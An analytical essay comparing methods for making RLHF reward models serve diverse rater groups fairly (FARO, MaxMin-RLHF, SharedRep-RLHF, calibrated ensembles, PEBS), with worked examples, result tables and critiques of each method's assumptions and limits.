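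The conditions use probabilities because a count of correct rankings gives no gradient for training. The gap in probabilities is not an upper limit on the gap in correct rankings, although the paper treats it as one. For example, if $p_w$ is 0.9 on six of one group's comparisons and 0.1 on the other four, and 0.58 on all ten of another group's, both groups average 0.58, but accuracy is 60% for the first and 100% for the second.

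FARO also depends on sampling. Its fairness guarantee includes an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so the term shrinks only if that group supplies more labels.

When groups conflict, FARO-dp can make the model useless to both. In the two-group example, where 80% of A and 30% of B choose answer 1, a model that predicts answer 1 with probability $p$ has an average $p_w$ of $0.2 + 0.6p$ for A and $0.7 - 0.4p$ for B. These are equal only at $p = 0.5$, where the model favors neither answer. Giving the model the rater's group as an input, which FARO allows, would avoid this, but the developer would then need to know each user's group when using the reward.

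### Does a fairer reward produce a fairer language model?

The paper's transfer theorem compares two language models trained from the same starting point with the same penalty for drifting from it. One uses a FARO reward and the other an ordinary reward. If $\Delta$ is the fairness gap, then

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{FARO}}) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ordinary}}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ covers imperfect optimisation. This guarantees that FARO won't make the language model much less fair, but not that it will make it fairer. If we measure fairness by the language model's implicit reward, as in DPO, the link is almost automatic, because the implicit reward differences of the optimal language model equal those of the reward model. That wouldn't show that the new answers it writes suit every group equally well.

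A second result shows that fine-tuning can widen the gap by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. This limit is uninformative once $K$ reaches 0.5, because it is then at least 1, and a gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

The researchers trained FARO rewards on PRISM, grouping comparisons by the raters' demographics, and tested the rewards on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that there isn't enough information, and the bias score measures how much a model relies on stereotypes instead.

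| Model | Bias before FARO | FARO-dp | FARO-eo | FARO-cf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on questions with a clear answer changed by less than 2 points. Another test used FARO rewards to pick the best of ten answers to prompts that mention demographic groups. For Gemma, the toxicity of the chosen answers relative to unselected ones fell from 0.71 to between 0.19 and 0.46, but it hardly changed for the other two models.

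These results concern the people described in a text, but the groups used in training were groups of raters. The paper also allows groups of users, whose attributes a classifier would infer. A model can stop stereotyping disabled people in its answers without predicting disabled raters' choices any better, and the main results don't include accuracy for any rater group. The baseline was also the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without the fairness condition, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM itself.

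### One reward for each group

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group. It doesn't need demographic labels, but it does need a record of which comparisons came from the same person. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' comparisons, and repeats. The developer chooses the number of groups.

The language model $\pi$ then maximises the reward of the worst-off group $u$, minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point:

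$$\max_\pi \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In practice, each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the answers for that group.

GPT-4 simulated the raters in the larger experiments. With equal groups, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the two groups' preferences conflict. The clustering method put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds. But the two groups were the same size in that test, so it doesn't show that the method can find a small group.

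In three experiments with two groups each, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the starting model's 54.5–60.0% of the time. With a pooled reward model, the win rate was 52.0–56.0% when the training data was balanced, and only 45–46% for the minority when the data had a 10:1 imbalance. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was higher than the balanced pooled model's for all six groups, but by as little as 0.8 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

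A deeper problem is that the objective compares reward levels between groups, and pairwise comparisons of answers cannot determine those levels. In the two-group example, group A's reward is 1.39 higher for answer 1 than for answer 2, while group B's is 0.85 higher for answer 2 than for answer 1. If we leave out the drift penalty, the outcome depends on the zero point of each group's reward scale.

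| How rewards are measured | How often the model gives answer 1 |
|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred answer scores 0 | 38% |
| The same, but with 5 added to all of B's rewards | 100% |
| Gain over a starting model that gives each answer half the time | 50% |

All three fit the human choices equally well. Measuring gains over the starting model removes the arbitrary constants but still treats a group whose members choose less consistently as having less at stake. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that comparisons leave an unknown constant for each group, which they fix by making assumptions about the form of the reward. A developer who uses either method is therefore deciding how to weigh the groups against each other, perhaps without realising it.

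### When the worst-off group is small

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps the majority's labels from outweighing a small group's, but each model then has only its own group's labels to learn from. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with different group sizes, the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

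SharedRep-RLHF addresses this by learning part of the reward from everyone. It writes group $u$'s weights as

$$\theta_u = Bw_u,$$

where $B$ contains $K$ shared patterns of preference and $w_u$ says how much each pattern counts for the group. Suppose a reward model has 768 features and $K = 2$. A separate reward would need 768 weights from the group's own labels, while SharedRep-RLHF needs only two, and these must add up to 1. The language model then maximises the worst-off group's reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

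Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error for each group that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, not with the group's share of it. This can't hold in general, because if a group supplied no labels, nothing would determine its weights $w_u$. Their proof treats everyone's comparisons as evidence about each group's weights, but $w_u$ affects only the predictions for group $u$. Sharing reduces the number of labels each group has to supply, but every group still has to supply some.

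They tested the method on film reviews and school maths problems, using formulas instead of human raters. For reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted short, positive ones. For maths, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred ones that ask guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

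| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The review results show that sampling and modelling complement each other. SharedRep-RLHF with 1% minority data helped the minority slightly more than MaxMin-RLHF with 20%, and combining sharing with more minority data gave the highest score. On the maths problems, separate rewards did better than sharing once the minority supplied 15% of the data. But SharedRep-RLHF got its highest maths score with the least minority data, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were large.

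The extended version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), adds a chatbot test in which the majority was the worse-off group. With a 1% minority, the minority's score rose from −0.04 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.02 under SharedRep-RLHF, but the majority's fell from −0.12 to −0.33, so the new method did worse for the group it was supposed to protect. Identifying the worst-off group can also take a lot of data. In the paper's theory, halving the relevant difference between the groups multiplies the number of labels needed by 16.

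Separating preferences can help even when labels are not noisy. In a controlled experiment without noise, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that separating types of preference during reward training raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

### Representing disagreement without group labels

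Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models without asking people to identify themselves. If 70% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, reward models with 70% of the total weight should rank answer 1 first. An ensemble that matches people's preferences in this way for every pair of answers is pairwise calibrated. If $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that prefer answer 1 and $p^*$ is the share of people who do, the calibration error is the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ across pairs.

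The method needs votes from several people on each pair. It trains one reward model on the observed vote shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and adjusts the weights. On four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 votes per pair, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model. One of these datasets used model scores instead of human votes.

That comparison is easy for the ensemble to win, because it counts only which answer the single model ranks first. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also express a 70/30 split, through a reward gap of 0.85. The ensemble's advantage comes during optimisation. A language model optimised against the single reward would give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, whereas an ensemble trains a separate language model on each reward, which preserves the minority ranking.

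An ensemble of reward models can still leave out small groups. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, an ensemble that ignores them has a calibration error of only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Halpern and colleagues prove that achieving an error of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of reward models proportional to at most $1/\varepsilon$, but a target of 0.01 would allow an ensemble to ignore any such group of up to 10%. They also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, which guards against extreme views but could also remove a small group's views.

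Sampling still matters here because the ensemble reproduces the shares of opinion among raters, not the public. If a group makes up 20% of the public but 5% of raters, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble will give its views too little weight. The target is also noisy when each pair gets few votes. With four votes on a pair that splits people 70/30, the observed share is typically off by 23 points.

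The ensemble still needs a rule for deciding which answer each user gets, and Halpern and colleagues describe three options. A chatbot could show a range of answers or merge them into one, use the user's stated preferences to select a model, or pick a model at random according to its weight. In the two-group example, random selection would match the preferences of A's members 62% of the time and B's members 42% of the time, compared with 80% and 30% if the chatbot always gave answer 1. Random selection therefore helps B but lowers the population average from 70% to 58%.

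### Calibrating scores for each rater

People also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a pooled reward model and converts its score $r$ into a prediction of rater $j$'s rating:

$$\hat{s}_j = \alpha_j r + \beta_j.$$

The offset $\beta_j$ reflects how generous the person is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ reflects how strongly their ratings respond to the model's score. With few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, so PEBS pulls them towards the average rater's. A person's own estimate gets the weight

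$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $V$ is the error variance of the person's estimate. With Raj's values for PRISM offsets, a person's own estimate gets a weight of about 0.51 after five ratings and 0.81 after 20.

Raj trained the underlying 7-billion-parameter reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 5,402 from 278 others. It predicted 64.0% of these unseen raters' choices correctly, about 3 percentage points more than a model with 0.5 billion parameters. PEBS can't improve this figure, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change the order of the answers. If the pooled model favours the answer that most of group B rejects, it will still do so after calibration.

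PEBS improves the prediction of ratings, reducing the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%) on PRISM's 100-point scale. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the benefit concerns reward levels, which cancel out in comparisons.

PEBS starts to help at about five ratings per person, while fitting each person separately takes about 20 to break even. This gives samplers a useful target, since five ratings from each of 20 people could improve calibration more than two from each of 50. But calibration made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and it pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. Demographics could not replace individual ratings, since only gender, of six attributes, was clearly related to the raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

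### What each method needs, and who decides

The table compares these methods with fair sampling for a pooled reward model.

| Method | Information needed for training | Information needed in use | With scarce data | With conflicting preferences | Who decides between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sampling | Each rater's or prompt's group | None | Collects the missing labels | Moves the single ranking towards one group | Developer, through each group's share |
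| FARO | Group for each comparison | None, unless group is an input | Guarantee weakens for small groups | Can make predictions equally poor | Developer, through the groups and permitted gaps |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Rater IDs or groups | None | Small groups' rewards are unreliable | Favours the worst-off group | Developer, partly through how rewards are scaled |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Groups, or rater IDs to find them | None | Borrows from other groups' labels | Favours the worst-off group | Developer, partly through how rewards are scaled |
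| Calibrated ensemble | Several votes per pair | None, or the user's preference | Can miss small groups | Keeps several rankings | User, developer or chance |
| PEBS | Rater IDs and numerical ratings | User's ID and about five ratings | Falls back on the average rater | Leaves the pooled ranking unchanged | Whoever supplied most of the labels |

FARO, MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF can produce one language model for everyone, so nobody has to reveal their group to use it. But that model is a compromise between groups, and two people who want different answers to the same question both have to use it. Only methods that learn something about the user, or let the user choose, can give each of them what they want.

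### The case for one shared reward

Using a single reward model is simpler and takes less computing than using several. *MPO* (2025) points out that training several reward models and optimising a language model against them takes a lot of computing, and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. A calibrated ensemble may require a separate language model for each reward. Developers who use a single reward model also don't have to infer anyone's religion or ethnicity, or decide which groups deserve their own reward model.

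Separate rewards may bring little benefit when groups mostly agree. On PRISM, Chen and colleagues gained more from a better pooled model than from personal information. The strongest results for separate rewards come from simulated groups designed to have different tastes. Halpern and colleagues accept that a shared standard may be suitable for safety, and they keep their ensembles small to avoid reinforcing people's existing biases.

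A shared reward model can also accommodate individual wishes if users state them in the prompt. For example, a grieving user could ask for a reply that draws on their faith. The model can learn to favour such replies when users ask for them, provided that its training data include such requests and suitable answers. Fair sampling can help collect both. But people whose preferences differ from the default have to keep explaining what they want, while everyone else gets what they want without asking.
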